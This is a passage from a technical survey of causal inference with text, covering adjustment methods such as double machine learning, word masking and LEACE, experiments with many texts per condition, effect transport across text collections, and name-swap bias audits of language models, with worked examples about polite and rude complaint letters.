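| Stolen card | 5 days | 4 days | 20% |
| Disputed fee | 15 days | 14 days | 80% |

An analyst can tell from the pair (15, 14) that the letter is about a fee, but not whether its writer was polite, so there is overlap. If two topics had the same pair, the analyst could safely pool them, since a difference that doesn't change the response can't cause confounding.

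In the first of three steps, Gui and Veitch train a network to predict the response. They start from DistilBERT, a small language model that TextCause also uses, and add three output layers (heads). One head learns to predict the response from polite letters only and another from rude letters only, which prevents the network from ignoring the label. The third head predicts the label. Gui and Veitch discard its output, but training it discourages the network from dropping features related to both tone and response. To avoid overfitting, they split the letters into five groups and predict the responses in each group with a network trained on the other four.

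Second, they estimate the propensity score g from the two predictions alone. A flexible statistical method can learn this relationship from far fewer letters than it would need if its input were a vector of several hundred numbers.

Third, they combine the predictions by double machine learning. With n₁ for the number of polite letters and Q̂₀ for the predicted response to the same letter if it were rude, the estimate is

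(1/n₁) · [ Σ over polite letters (Y − Q̂₀) − Σ over rude letters g/(1 − g) · (Y − Q̂₀) ].

The first sum compares each polite letter's actual wait with the wait predicted for it had it been rude. The second sum corrects for errors in those predictions. It measures the errors on rude letters, where the wait under rudeness is known, and gives more weight to rude letters that resemble polite ones.

Suppose the network underestimates the difference between the topics and predicts that rude letters about stolen cards will wait 7 days and rude letters about fees 13 days, instead of 5 and 15. The first sum gives [20 × (4 − 7) + 80 × (14 − 13)] / 100 = +0.2 days, so politeness appears to cause a slight delay. The correction is [80 × 0.25 × (5 − 7) + 20 × 4 × (15 − 13)] / 100 = 1.2 days. The final estimate is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1 day, which is correct.

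The correction worked because the predictions, though wrong, still differed between the two topics. If the network had made the same two predictions for every letter, g would be 0.5 throughout and the formula would give the naive five-day delay. The method can correct the estimate when the outcome model misjudges how strongly a confounder affects the outcome, but not when the model misses the confounder.

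Gui and Veitch also prove how accurate the network must be for the usual confidence intervals to be valid. If the estimate relies on the outcome model alone, the model's typical error must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of letters n grows. With the correction, the error only needs to shrink faster than 1/n^¼, because the errors of the two models multiply. At 10,000 letters, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^¼ is 0.1.

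### How well the pair works

To test the method, Gui and Veitch simulated a response to each of 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was whether the review gave five stars rather than one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They varied the true effect (0 or 1), the noise and the strength of the confounding, for a total of eight settings. Without adjustment, the estimates were off by 1.07 to 2.14. Estimates from the outcome model alone, which was adapted from TextCause, were off by 0.08 to 0.56. The full method was off by 0.002 to 0.11, though it did slightly worse than the outcome model in one setting.

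The two methods differed more in their confidence intervals. The 95 percent intervals from the outcome model alone contained the true effect in 0 to 2 percent of runs, and those from the full method in 57 to 87 percent. Gui and Veitch attribute the full method's shortfall to errors in the outcome model, since coverage approached 95 percent in the runs with the most accurate predictions.

The choice of propensity model mattered a great deal. Even a nearest-neighbour method is good enough in theory, but in these tests it reduced coverage to between 0 and 39 percent. Plain logistic regression did as well as the best alternative. An analyst with real letters couldn't make this comparison, because she wouldn't know the true effect.

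For the complaints to the US consumer agency, the naive estimate was that politeness lowered the chance of a timely response by 3.8 percentage points. The full method gave a rise of 20.0 points (interval 17.1 to 22.9), and the outcome model alone gave a rise of 19.5 points (interval 19.1 to 19.9). The outcome model's interval is surely too narrow, given how such intervals performed in the simulations.

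These results fit poorly with the TextCause study of the same agency's complaints, where the naive estimate was +3.0 percent and the adjusted one +10.3. Neubrander and colleagues, who reran TextCause, report that its published code subtracts the treated average from the untreated one. If the complaints figures came from that code uncorrected, reversing their signs would make the naive estimates similar (−3.0 and −3.8), but the adjusted ones would have opposite signs. Either way, two careful attempts to adjust for the text of similar complaints differ by about ten points or more, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

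### Hiding the words that define the treatment

Neubrander and colleagues study treatments defined by a word list, such as positive or negative sentiment in a review. They remove the listed words from the text, use a model to compute a representation of what remains, and adjust for that representation. The outcome is still the reader's response to the complete text.

The simplest version, deletion masking, drops the listed words. Neubrander and colleagues prove that it preserves overlap if the remaining text reveals nothing about the treatment beyond what the true confounders reveal. In the office example, deletion would remove the tone words and leave text that indicates the topic, so every propensity score would stay between 0.2 and 0.8.

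The condition is hard to meet for politeness. Deleting "please" and "thank you" from the polite complaint leaves "Could you look into the $35 fee on my May statement? For your help." A reader can still tell that the letter was polite. Neubrander and colleagues think the approach extends to politeness if the analyst can find and remove all the cues that define it, but their experiments use only word lists.

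Deletion suits topic models, which ignore word order and describe each document as a mixture of topics, or sets of words that tend to occur together. Language models use word order, so for them the researchers instead replace each listed word with a placeholder. This replacement masking lacks the guarantee, because the placeholder itself reveals the label if every polite letter contains a listed word and no rude letter does.

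To reduce this problem, they train the network on masked text but compute the final representations from the original text. Because the listed words are masked during this training, the network should not learn to use them as a shortcut. The words did appear in its earlier general training, so they may still have some influence. In three of four simulated settings, computing the final representations from the original text gave smaller errors than computing them from the masked text.

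They also add a penalty during training when a predicted propensity score falls outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty grows if fewer than 90 percent of the letters have scores in that range.

### Why erasing all trace of the treatment fails

It may seem simpler to keep the full representation and remove everything in it that predicts the label, as LEACE does for linear predictors. Neubrander and colleagues compared LEACE with masking in 1,000 simulations with a known true effect of 0.5. They used topic models to generate documents from 20 topics, one containing only treatment words and another only control words.

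| Adjustment | Documents with a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Bias with outcome regression | Bias with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 topics | 99.98% | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Topics after masking | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| All 20 topics after LEACE | 0.02% | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The naive difference in means also had a bias of 0.110. LEACE produced nearly perfect overlap and no adjustment at all.

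A confounder, by definition, predicts the treatment. In the office, topic is the only confounder, and it predicts tone. A method that deletes everything that predicts tone therefore deletes the topic, which leaves the analyst with the naive difference of five days. More generally, after LEACE every remaining feature has the same average in polite and rude letters. A linear outcome model can't use these features to explain any of the gap between the two groups, so it attributes the whole gap to tone.

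The table also shows that poor overlap harms some estimators more than others. With all 20 topics, nearly every propensity score was extreme, yet outcome regression was off by only 0.019. The simulated response was a linear function of the topics, so a linear model could extrapolate correctly to combinations absent from the data. Weighting does not model the response, and its bias was almost as large as the naive estimate's. In one variant of the simulation, where documents mixed many topics and each topic spread over many words, outcome regression on all the topics was so accurate that masking did not improve it.

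### Masking on real reviews and complaints

For a more realistic test, Neubrander and colleagues used Amazon reviews of about 13,500 health and personal-care products, joining all the reviews of each product into one text. They kept only reviews whose sentiment words all came from a positive list or all from a negative one, and simulated responses that depended on the sentiment and the kind of product. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) over 100 simulations.

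| Method | Yes-or-no response, weak confounding | Yes-or-no response, strong confounding | Numerical response, weak confounding | Numerical response, strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| TextCause | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Gui and Veitch, dropping extreme scores | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gui and Veitch, capping extreme scores | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
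| Masking with the penalty | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Masking performed clearly better for yes-or-no responses, but its advantage was smaller or absent for numerical ones. With Gui and Veitch's method, only 2 to 6 percent of propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 87 to 98 percent with masking.

The design favours masking in two ways. Neubrander and colleagues extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so masking can't hide them. They also estimated the propensity scores for Gui and Veitch's method with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Gui and Veitch had found that the choice of this model matters greatly, and that AdaBoost, which usually also combines decision trees, performed badly. Some of the extreme scores may therefore come from the forest rather than from the pair of predictions.

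When Neubrander and colleagues kept the masking but dropped the penalty, only 16 to 27 percent of the propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9, but the errors were smaller than before in three of the four settings and only slightly larger in the fourth. Scores near 0 or 1 may reflect real confounding, so having few scores in that range doesn't prove that the estimate is bad. When they made the penalty very strong, all the scores moved into the range, but the error rose in some settings because the network had to discard confounders to satisfy the penalty. The same thing happened with LEACE, to a greater degree.

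They also tried the penalty without masking. This needs no word list, so it could be used for politeness. It had smaller errors than TextCause in all four settings, but combining the penalty with masking was better in three of them.

Finally, they analysed 8,000 complaints to the US consumer agency. The treatment was hedging instead of politeness, so they compared complaints full of words such as "maybe" with complaints full of confident words. Hedged complaints were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. With masking, the difference was 0.6 points (95 percent interval −3.5 to +2.3).

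Neubrander and colleagues conclude that hedging has no effect on timely responses, but the interval is too wide to support that. It contains both zero and the naive estimate of −3.3. The adjustment may have removed a bias of about 3 points, or the two estimates may differ mostly by chance.

### How much of the text to keep

Lin and colleagues give a bound on the bias that can be used to compare summaries of different lengths. The bound is the product of σ, the outcome model's typical error; ν, which grows as overlap gets worse; and two terms that the analyst has to guess. A longer summary usually reduces σ (they call this better fidelity) but increases ν, so neither a very short summary nor a very long one is ideal.

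For an average over all letters, ν² is the average of 1/[e(1 − e)], where e is the propensity score. Suppose an analyst adjusts for topic alone, which leaves a typical error of 0.10 in the predicted response. The propensity scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so ν is 2.5 and σν is 0.25. She then switches to a language-model vector that reduces the error to 0.04 but pushes the propensity scores to 0.01 and 0.99. Now ν is about 10 and σν is 0.40. The vector predicts the response better, but the possible bias is larger unless the vector also omits much less of the relevant information.

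Gui and Veitch average over polite letters only, which makes the overlap requirement easier to satisfy. Every polite letter still needs comparable rude ones, but a rude letter that nobody would write politely no longer violates the requirement. Lin and colleagues made the same choice in their study of Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The treatment was which drug the writer took, and the outcome was whether the writer lost more than 5 percent of their body weight. A clinical trial had already measured the difference between the drugs, so the researchers could check their estimates against its result.

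They compared lists of word categories, vectors from several language models, a hybrid called SenteCon that scores word categories with a language model, and seven facts that other researchers had extracted by prompting GPT-3.5. One version of SenteCon came closest to the trial. That version and the extracted facts also had the highest robustness values, meaning that more information would have to be missing from them than from the others to put the sign of the estimate in doubt.

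The number of dimensions predicted overlap poorly. The vector from the language model MPNet had by far the worst overlap, while vectors of the same length from BERT and RoBERTa did much better. Compressing the MPNet and RoBERTa vectors to 200 dimensions improved overlap with little loss of fidelity, and moved both estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it.

This is weak evidence for any ranking, though, because every estimate's interval contained both the trial's result and zero. ν² is an average of squares and can't be negative, but its estimate was negative for several representations, and Lin and colleagues suspect noise. With data like these, an analyst can't rely on the overlap measure to choose between similar representations.

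### When the text is only a confounder

In the Reddit study, no reader responds to the posts. The drug acts on the writer's body, and the post only helps to adjust for the writer's circumstances. But if the treatment affects the text, the text can contain information about the treatment beyond what the confounder explains. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) call this treatment leakage in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*.

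In the study of whether customers with a lawyer get faster answers, the analyst uses the letter to measure how serious the case is. But some letters contain the sentence "My lawyer advised me to write to you." If she adjusts for the whole letter, she loses overlap, because that sentence reveals the treatment. She also adjusts for a consequence of the treatment, which can create a separate bias.

Daoud and colleagues used artificial documents to demonstrate the damage. They had the language model GPT-2 write some paragraphs influenced by the treatment and others influenced by an unmeasured confounder. The true effect was 5.

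| Text used in the adjustment | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (measured variables only) | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.1 |
| Complete documents | −7.0 | −9.4 to −4.6 |
| Documents without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| Documents without the treatment or confounder paragraphs | −2.9 | −5.1 to −0.6 |

Adjusting for the complete documents was worse than not using the text at all. Removing the treatment paragraphs, which Daoud and colleagues call distillation, recovered most of the effect. They could remove exactly the right paragraphs only because they had generated them. Otherwise, a person would have to read the documents and decide what to remove. That is possible if the treatment appears in separate passages, as with the sentence about the lawyer, but not if it changes the tone of the whole text.

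*Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of predicting which products will respond to a discount. It adds a training penalty when a network's internal representation predicts the discount. Like the similar overlap penalty, this can suppress useful features along with the leaked information about the discount.

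The treatment is easier to separate from the rest of the text in the lawyer study than in the politeness study. Deleting "My lawyer advised me to write to you" removes a clue to the treatment but keeps the text that shows how serious the case is. In the politeness study, a phrase such as "Could you look into the fee" conveys both the tone and the topic, so deleting words can't remove one and keep the other.

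### A classifier as the reader

An auditor who can run the classifier f would usually write the missing letters and score them. A regulator or an outside researcher may have only a file of old letters and their scores, and then has to adjust as if clerks had read the letters. Neither Gui and Veitch nor Neubrander and colleagues consider this case, but their definitions are enough to work out what would happen.

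The score is a function of the text alone, so a flexible enough network can reproduce it exactly. An exact fit disables the correction in double machine learning, which depends on the outcome model's errors on rude letters. If there are no such errors, the second sum in the formula is zero, and the estimate is the average over polite letters of the actual score minus the predicted score under rudeness. That prediction is an extrapolation, because it comes from a head trained only on rude letters, and it can't be checked against anything in the file.

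Suppose f starts at 0.40, adds 0.05 for every rude phrase, such as "Shame on you", and subtracts 0.05 for every courtesy. Polite letters contain one to three courtesies and no rude phrases. Rude letters contain one to three rude phrases and no courtesies. The average count is two in both cases, so polite letters score 0.30 on average and rude letters score 0.50. If the letters are otherwise alike, replacing the rude phrases with courtesies has an average effect of −0.20.

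If we train a network with one head for each tone on these scores, the simplest rule for the polite head is "0.40 minus 0.05 per courtesy", and for the rude head "0.40 plus 0.05 per rude phrase". Each rule fits the letters of its own tone perfectly. But a polite letter contains no rude phrases, so the rude head predicts 0.40 for it. The estimated effect is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the fit. A different network might fit the rude letters equally well and predict 0.50 for a letter without rude phrases, because every rude letter in the file contains at least one.

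The propensity scores show that overlap fails. The rude head predicts exactly 0.40 for every polite letter and at least 0.45 for every rude one, so the pair of predictions is enough to tell whether a letter is rude. Gui and Veitch recommend checking the propensity scores, and an auditor who skipped this check would report −0.10 with great confidence.

Masking gives the right answer in this example if the word list contains all the courtesies and all the rude phrases. The masked letters are then alike, and comparing the original scores gives 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. But if the auditor masks only the courtesies, every rude letter still contains a rude phrase, and a network can recover the label from it.

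### Does the reader respond to the property or to the words?

The pair of predictions failed because the example violates Gui and Veitch's causal model. In that model, tone-only words can affect the response only through the label, so a letter with one "thank you" should get the same average response as a letter with three. The classifier in the example gives them 0.35 and 0.25.

Anyone with access to f can test this assumption directly by changing which courtesies a polite letter contains, and how many, while keeping everything else the same, and then comparing the scores. If the score changes while the label stays "polite", f is responding to the words. To judge the size of the problem, one can compare the spread of scores among polite versions with the difference between polite and rude versions. In the example the spread is 0.10 and the difference is 0.20, so the assumption is badly wrong.

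With clerks, the same test would need a large sample. Suppose that waiting times have a standard deviation of 5 days and that two ways of saying thank you differ in their effect by half a day. A researcher would need roughly 1,600 answers to each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The assumption may seem harmless for human readers because few studies could show that it fails.

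There is already reason to doubt it for language models, since harmless paraphrases changed a model's answers to the medical exam questions. If the test fails, the effect of politeness is still meaningful, but it depends on the wordings in the file. If the auditor responds by narrowing the treatment to particular words, she can also use masking.

### The classifier's own hidden state

If an auditor with full access to f uses its final hidden state as the adjustment representation, she removes the effect that she wants to measure. Because f computes the score from this vector, the vector contains everything in the letter that matters to f.

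Write h(x) for the final hidden state of letter x. The score is f(x) = s(w · h(x) + c), where w is a fixed vector of weights, c is a constant and s is a function that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Two letters with the same h have the same score, whatever their tone. For every value of h at which both tones occur,

E[f(X) | T=1, h] − E[f(X) | T=0, h] = 0.

Suppose rewriting a rude complaint politely lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.30. The auditor looks for a rude complaint with the same hidden state as the polite version. If she finds one, it also scores 0.30, perhaps because it is about something trivial, and she concludes that politeness makes no difference. If she finds none, overlap fails. She cannot recover the effect of −0.20 in either case.

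The hidden state is a mediator because the tone changes the text, the text changes the hidden state, and the hidden state determines the score. The result also holds for earlier layers if the auditor adjusts for a layer's complete state and the rest of the computation depends on nothing else. Adjusting for the state of an independent copy of the same pretrained model is safer, but if she trains that copy to predict f's scores, its final state will come to resemble f's and the estimated effect will shrink towards zero.

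Gui and Veitch's pair avoids this problem, even though the auditor also learns the pair from the scores. Among letters with the pair (0.50, 0.30), the rude ones score 0.50 and the polite ones 0.30, so adjusting for the pair preserves the difference. The auditor still needs letters of both tones with that pair, and a head that extrapolates correctly. Imai and Nakamura also adjust for hidden states, but they take them from the model that generated the text, not from the reader, so the argument above doesn't apply to their method.

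## Experiments with many texts per condition

Adjustment is for letters that customers wrote. A researcher who writes the letters herself can keep tone from correlating with length or topic, but only if she writes enough of them.

An experiment with one text per condition, like the one with the pair of campaign advertisements, estimates what Fong and Grimmer call a local effect, which holds only for that pair of texts. Suppose the researcher sends a polite letter about the $35 fee to 10,000 clerks and a rude one to another 10,000, and the polite one gets an answer a day sooner. She can be nearly certain that clerks treat these two letters differently, but she has no evidence about polite letters that are shorter, concern a stolen card or use other courtesies.

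### The Hong Kong experiment

Fong and Grimmer wrote many texts for each condition in their survey about the Hong Kong protests, which they ran in December 2019 and again in October 2020. They wanted to know whether Americans become more willing to help the protesters after reading that the United States made a commitment to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. They used speeches in Congress to learn which other arguments usually accompany this one, and wrote passages for seven kinds of argument in all. They combined the passages at random. Each respondent read one of the resulting texts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. The table gives the effect of each argument in points, with standard errors in brackets.

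| Argument | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The US commitment to Hong Kong | 5.23 (1.74) | 2.68 (1.23) |
| The protesters' bravery | −0.72 (1.82) | 1.85 (1.38) |
| China's mistreatment of its citizens elsewhere | 0.97 (1.77) | 0.14 (1.39) |
| Protesters waving American flags | 0.04 (1.81) | −2.12 (1.41) |
| The threat from China to US security | −2.50 (1.86) | −2.07 (1.36) |
| Hong Kong's political system and economy | −0.44 (1.84) | −0.94 (1.35) |
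| China's breach of its treaty with Britain | −0.98 (1.81) | 0.75 (1.38) |
| Respondents | 1,983 | 2,072 |

Only the commitment had a statistically significant effect. The second estimate is about half the first, but the difference of 2.55 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so it may be due to chance.

Texts with the commitment contained one or two other arguments, and texts without it contained two or three. If every text had contained three arguments, adding the commitment would always have meant dropping another argument, and support might have risen only because the dropped argument was a bad one. But in the first run, every text with three arguments included the commitment, so texts with the commitment were longer on average. In the second run, the researchers randomized the number of arguments and the presence of the commitment independently. Length is unlikely to explain the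 effect anyway, because adding any of the other six arguments did not reliably raise support.

The commitment passage came in 100 versions. Some called the law a bill and others gave its name. Versions also differed in whether they dated the law to 1992, 27 years ago, the presidency of George H. W. Bush or some time ago, and in whether they said it protected Hong Kong's freedom, autonomy, right to govern itself or some combination of these. Since the other arguments also came in many versions, 555,660 texts were possible, and the respondents in each run read fewer than one in 200 of them.

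This variety let the researchers answer an objection without a new survey, which they would have needed if they had used a single pair of texts with a date in only one. Many texts mentioned dates in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which might make the commitment seem venerable or antiquated, or remind readers of a time when the United States dominated the world. Texts with such dates were more likely to include the commitment, by 24 percentage points in the first run and 22 in the second. Their ratings were also higher, by 2.29 points (standard error 1.24) and 1.32 points (1.23). When the researchers added dates to the regression, the effect of the commitment fell from 5.23 to 4.74 (1.83) in the first run and from 2.68 to 2.54 (1.16) in the second. Some of the dates belong to the commitment passage, so one could also count them as part of the treatment, but the choice makes little difference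 here.

### The mix of other components

The effects in the table are average marginal component effects, or AMCEs. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced this quantity for conjoint experiments. In one of its experiments, each respondent saw six pairs of invented presidential candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates varied in religion, education, profession, income, ethnicity, age, military service and gender, with 186,624 possible profiles.

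*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. In symbols,

AMCE = Σ_a [Ȳ(ℓ, a) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, a)] · π(a).

Here ℓ is the level of interest, such as having served in the military, and ℓ₀ is the reference level, not having served. A combination of all the other attributes is written a, Ȳ is the probability that people choose such a profile, and π(a) is the probability of that combination. The formula has the same form as Fong and Grimmer's average treatment effect, but in a conjoint experiment the researcher sets the weights π(a) by deciding how to draw the profiles.

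De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88 percent gave every level of an attribute the same probability. They then reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of political candidates. With equal probabilities, being a woman changed a congressional candidate's chances by −0.09 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.71 to 1.48), which looks like no effect. Weighting the profiles to match the members of the 115th Congress showed a disadvantage for women as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

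The weights matter only if the attribute of interest interacts with the others. For presidential candidates, gender interacted little with the other attributes, and the two sets of weights gave similar results. Where interactions are likely, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing the profiles from the distribution of interest. If the data already exist, the researcher can fit a model with interactions between pairs of attributes and reweight its estimates, with some loss of precision.

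An auditor makes the same choice when she picks the topics of her letters. In the earlier example, the average effect of politeness on the classifier's score changed sign when a data breach changed the mix of topics.

### Texts as a sample

A researcher who wants to know about polite letters in general has to treat her letters as a sample, just as she does her clerks. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists would show many people the same few dozen words and treat the words as a fixed effect, which means they calculated their standard errors as if those were the only words of interest. But their conclusions were about the language as a whole.

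Suppose that the average waits for letters of the same tone have a standard deviation of 2 days, and that clerks' answers to the same letter have a standard deviation of 5 days. A researcher has 10,000 clerks for each tone. With k letters per tone and n clerks per letter, the variance of the estimated effect is 2 × (2²/k + 5²/(kn)).

| Letters per tone | Clerks per letter | Standard error if she ignores the letters | Correct standard error |
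|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.07 days | 2.83 days |
| 100 | 100 | 0.08 days | 0.29 days |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.08 days | 0.08 days |

In the first design, she would report a precise estimate that is almost worthless for other letters. She couldn't discover the problem from her data, because one letter per tone gives no information about how much letters vary. In the last design, the usual standard error is correct without any special method, and the Hong Kong experiment comes close to this design.

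In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials to measure how often the usual tests find an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation among people or among words, but not both, produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. If the intended rate is 5 percent, that means false positives in at least half of all experiments.

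Clark's critics replied that researchers seldom draw their materials at random and independently. Schuurman (2011), summarizing this debate, notes that careful matching greatly reduces the bias. In the complaints office, the researcher could write each complaint in both tones, so that the polite and rude letters describe the same cases. Matching doesn't remove differences in how much politeness helps each complaint, so the number of complaints still limits what she can learn.

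### Carrying an effect to other texts

Even a large set of constructed texts may differ from the texts that people normally read. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, raise this objection to Fong and Grimmer's experiments and propose a way to carry an effect from an experiment's texts, the source, to another population of texts, the target. They weight each response by how much more common the text is in the target:

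estimated average response = (1/n) Σ [P_target(Xᵢ) / P_source(Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ.

They calculate this average separately for texts with and without the property, and subtract.

Suppose that in one office's experiment, half of the polite letters and half of the rude ones are about stolen cards, and the rest are about fees. Clerks answer letters about cards after 4 days if they are polite and 5 if they are rude, and letters about fees after 14 days if they are polite and 15 if they are rude. The effect of politeness is −1 day. In a second office, 80 percent of polite letters but only 20 percent of rude ones are about stolen cards. Stolen cards are therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common among polite letters there as in the experiment, so each polite letter about a stolen card gets a weight of 1.6, and each polite letter about a fee gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average for polite letters is 0.5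 × 1.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 14 = 6 days. For rude letters the weights are reversed and the average is 13 days, so the transported effect is −7 days.

Six of the seven days come from the difference in topics. Text-Transport estimates what Neubrander and colleagues call the effect of documents, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the property. Lin and colleagues chose to estimate this effect because optimism, for example, nearly always occurs with positive emotion, and its effect alone may be hard to interpret.

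In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights. The analyst can train a program to guess which collection a text came from. If the collections are equally large and the program gives a letter an 80 percent chance of belonging to the target, the letter's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The analyst can also describe each population to a language model in a prompt and calculate the probability the model assigns to the text under each description. The weight is the ratio of these probabilities, which are so small that slight errors in them can change the ratio a great deal.

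Lin and colleagues tested both on datasets where they also knew the responses to the target texts. The naive alternative in the table is a model trained on the source responses and used to predict responses to the target texts. Errors are in standard deviations of the target response.

| Method | Amazon reviews, instruments to office supplies | Sentences, positive to negative | Social media comments, Reddit to Gab |
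|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | 0.073 | 0.903 | 0.351 |
| Weights from a trained program | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.257 |
| Weights from a language model | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.943 |

Neither weighting method is reliably better. The lowest error, on Amazon reviews, came from an easy test, because the researchers had sorted the reviews with known probabilities and used those instead of the program's estimates.

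In the last dataset, crowd workers had marked comments as hate speech or not. Internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family had no significant effect on these judgements in the Reddit comments. When the researchers transported the effects to Gab, a platform that attracts users blocked by other sites, all three made readers less likely to judge a comment to be hate speech. Their direct estimates from Gab comments were consistent with these changes.

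The method can't make up for missing responses to kinds of text that the source lacks, as in Lin and colleagues' example of applying an effect from technical manuals to Shakespeare's poetry. It also adjusts for differences in the texts but not in the readers. The results for Gab therefore describe how crowd workers judge Gab comments, and Gab's own users might judge them differently.

An auditor who can run the classifier f seldom needs Text-Transport, because she can score the second office's letters directly. The method could help someone who has only old letters with their scores and new, unscored letters.

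### Ten thousand queries from 20 templates

Using many texts per condition is the easiest of the designs for human readers to apply to classifiers, because querying a classifier takes little time or money. This also makes it easy to collect many scores from very few texts.

Suppose an auditor writes 20 complaint templates, each with a polite and a rude version, and fills each template with 250 combinations of amounts, dates and account types. This gives 5,000 pairs of letters and 10,000 queries. Politeness lowers f's score by 0.03 on average. The standard deviation of this effect is 0.10 between templates but only 0.02 between fillings of the same template.

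If she treats the 5,000 pairs as independent, the standard error is 0.0014 and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.033 to −0.027. But 250 pairs from one template are nearly copies of one another. The share of the variance that lies between templates is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.02²), or 0.96, so the number of independent pairs is effectively

5,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.96) ≈ 21.

The correct standard error is 0.022, and the interval runs from −0.077 to +0.017, so the auditor can't tell whether f penalizes or rewards politeness. The simplest correct method is to average the differences within each template and treat the 20 averages as the data.

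With the same 10,000 queries, she could have learned far more by writing more templates.

| Templates | Pairs per template | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0032 |

The extra work is in writing the texts, so auditors increasingly ask language models to do it. However, if the bank accepts complaints only through 20 standard forms, the 20 templates are the whole population, and the choice of templates adds no sampling error.

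Clark's argument largely applies here too, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) uses it to question claims about what GPT-4 can do. Published audits vary widely in how many templates they use. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several audits in which researchers change the name in a prompt. One used 42 prompt templates and found that models gave worse advice when the name suggested a woman or a member of a racial minority, and the worst when it suggested a Black woman. If the effect varies much between templates, a study like that has about 42 independent observations, however many names and queries it uses.

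### Audits that change a name

Name audits of language models copy a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the method to 14 models. It used 6,006 real job postings from the United States, with four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

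GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names (95 percent interval 1.82 to 2.43). The difference comes from the 1,396 pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, 953 in favour of the White name and 443 in favour of the Black one. No later model significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, two more favoured them by about 0.4 points but not significantly after correction for the number of tests, and four showed no clear difference.

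Gao and colleagues grouped the pairs by posting when they calculated the intervals, so the four pairs for one job don't count as independent. Their evidence covers many jobs but only one prompt, and the claim that the bias reversed between generations of models rests on a single model from 2023.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) varied the question but used only 12 invented applications in each of three fields (hiring, lending and medical triage). Each application appeared under 40 names chosen to signal one of four racial groups and a gender. Five models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. The audit took 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

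None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than White names (interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was at most about half a percentage point in either direction. To measure rankings more precisely, the researchers added 600 groups of applications to the original 150. This narrowed the interval for the difference between Black and White names from (−0.090, +0.134) positions to (−0.044, +0.060). But the added groups reused the same 12 applications, so the estimate is more precise for those applications, not necessarily for hiring in general. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that 12 is few, and report that leaving out any one application changed the main estimates by no more than 0.02.

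A mistake in one of their side tests shows how easily aliasing can enter a design with many texts. To check whether the wording of the instructions mattered, they reran some hiring ratings under two paraphrases. The schedule gave each application only certain names, and Black names went to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones given White names averaged 3.39. Under one paraphrase, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the same applications under both instructions, the effect of the paraphrase was −0.01.

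The order of the applications mattered about as much as the names. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. The gap between these two effects could be due to chance, so the paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested an earlier finding that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests. The pattern didn't appear in their three fields. When they reran the original aid requests on the same five models, both effects had the original direction, but neither was significant. They conjecture that something in those requests produces the pattern, which would make it a local effect in Fong and Grimmer's sense.

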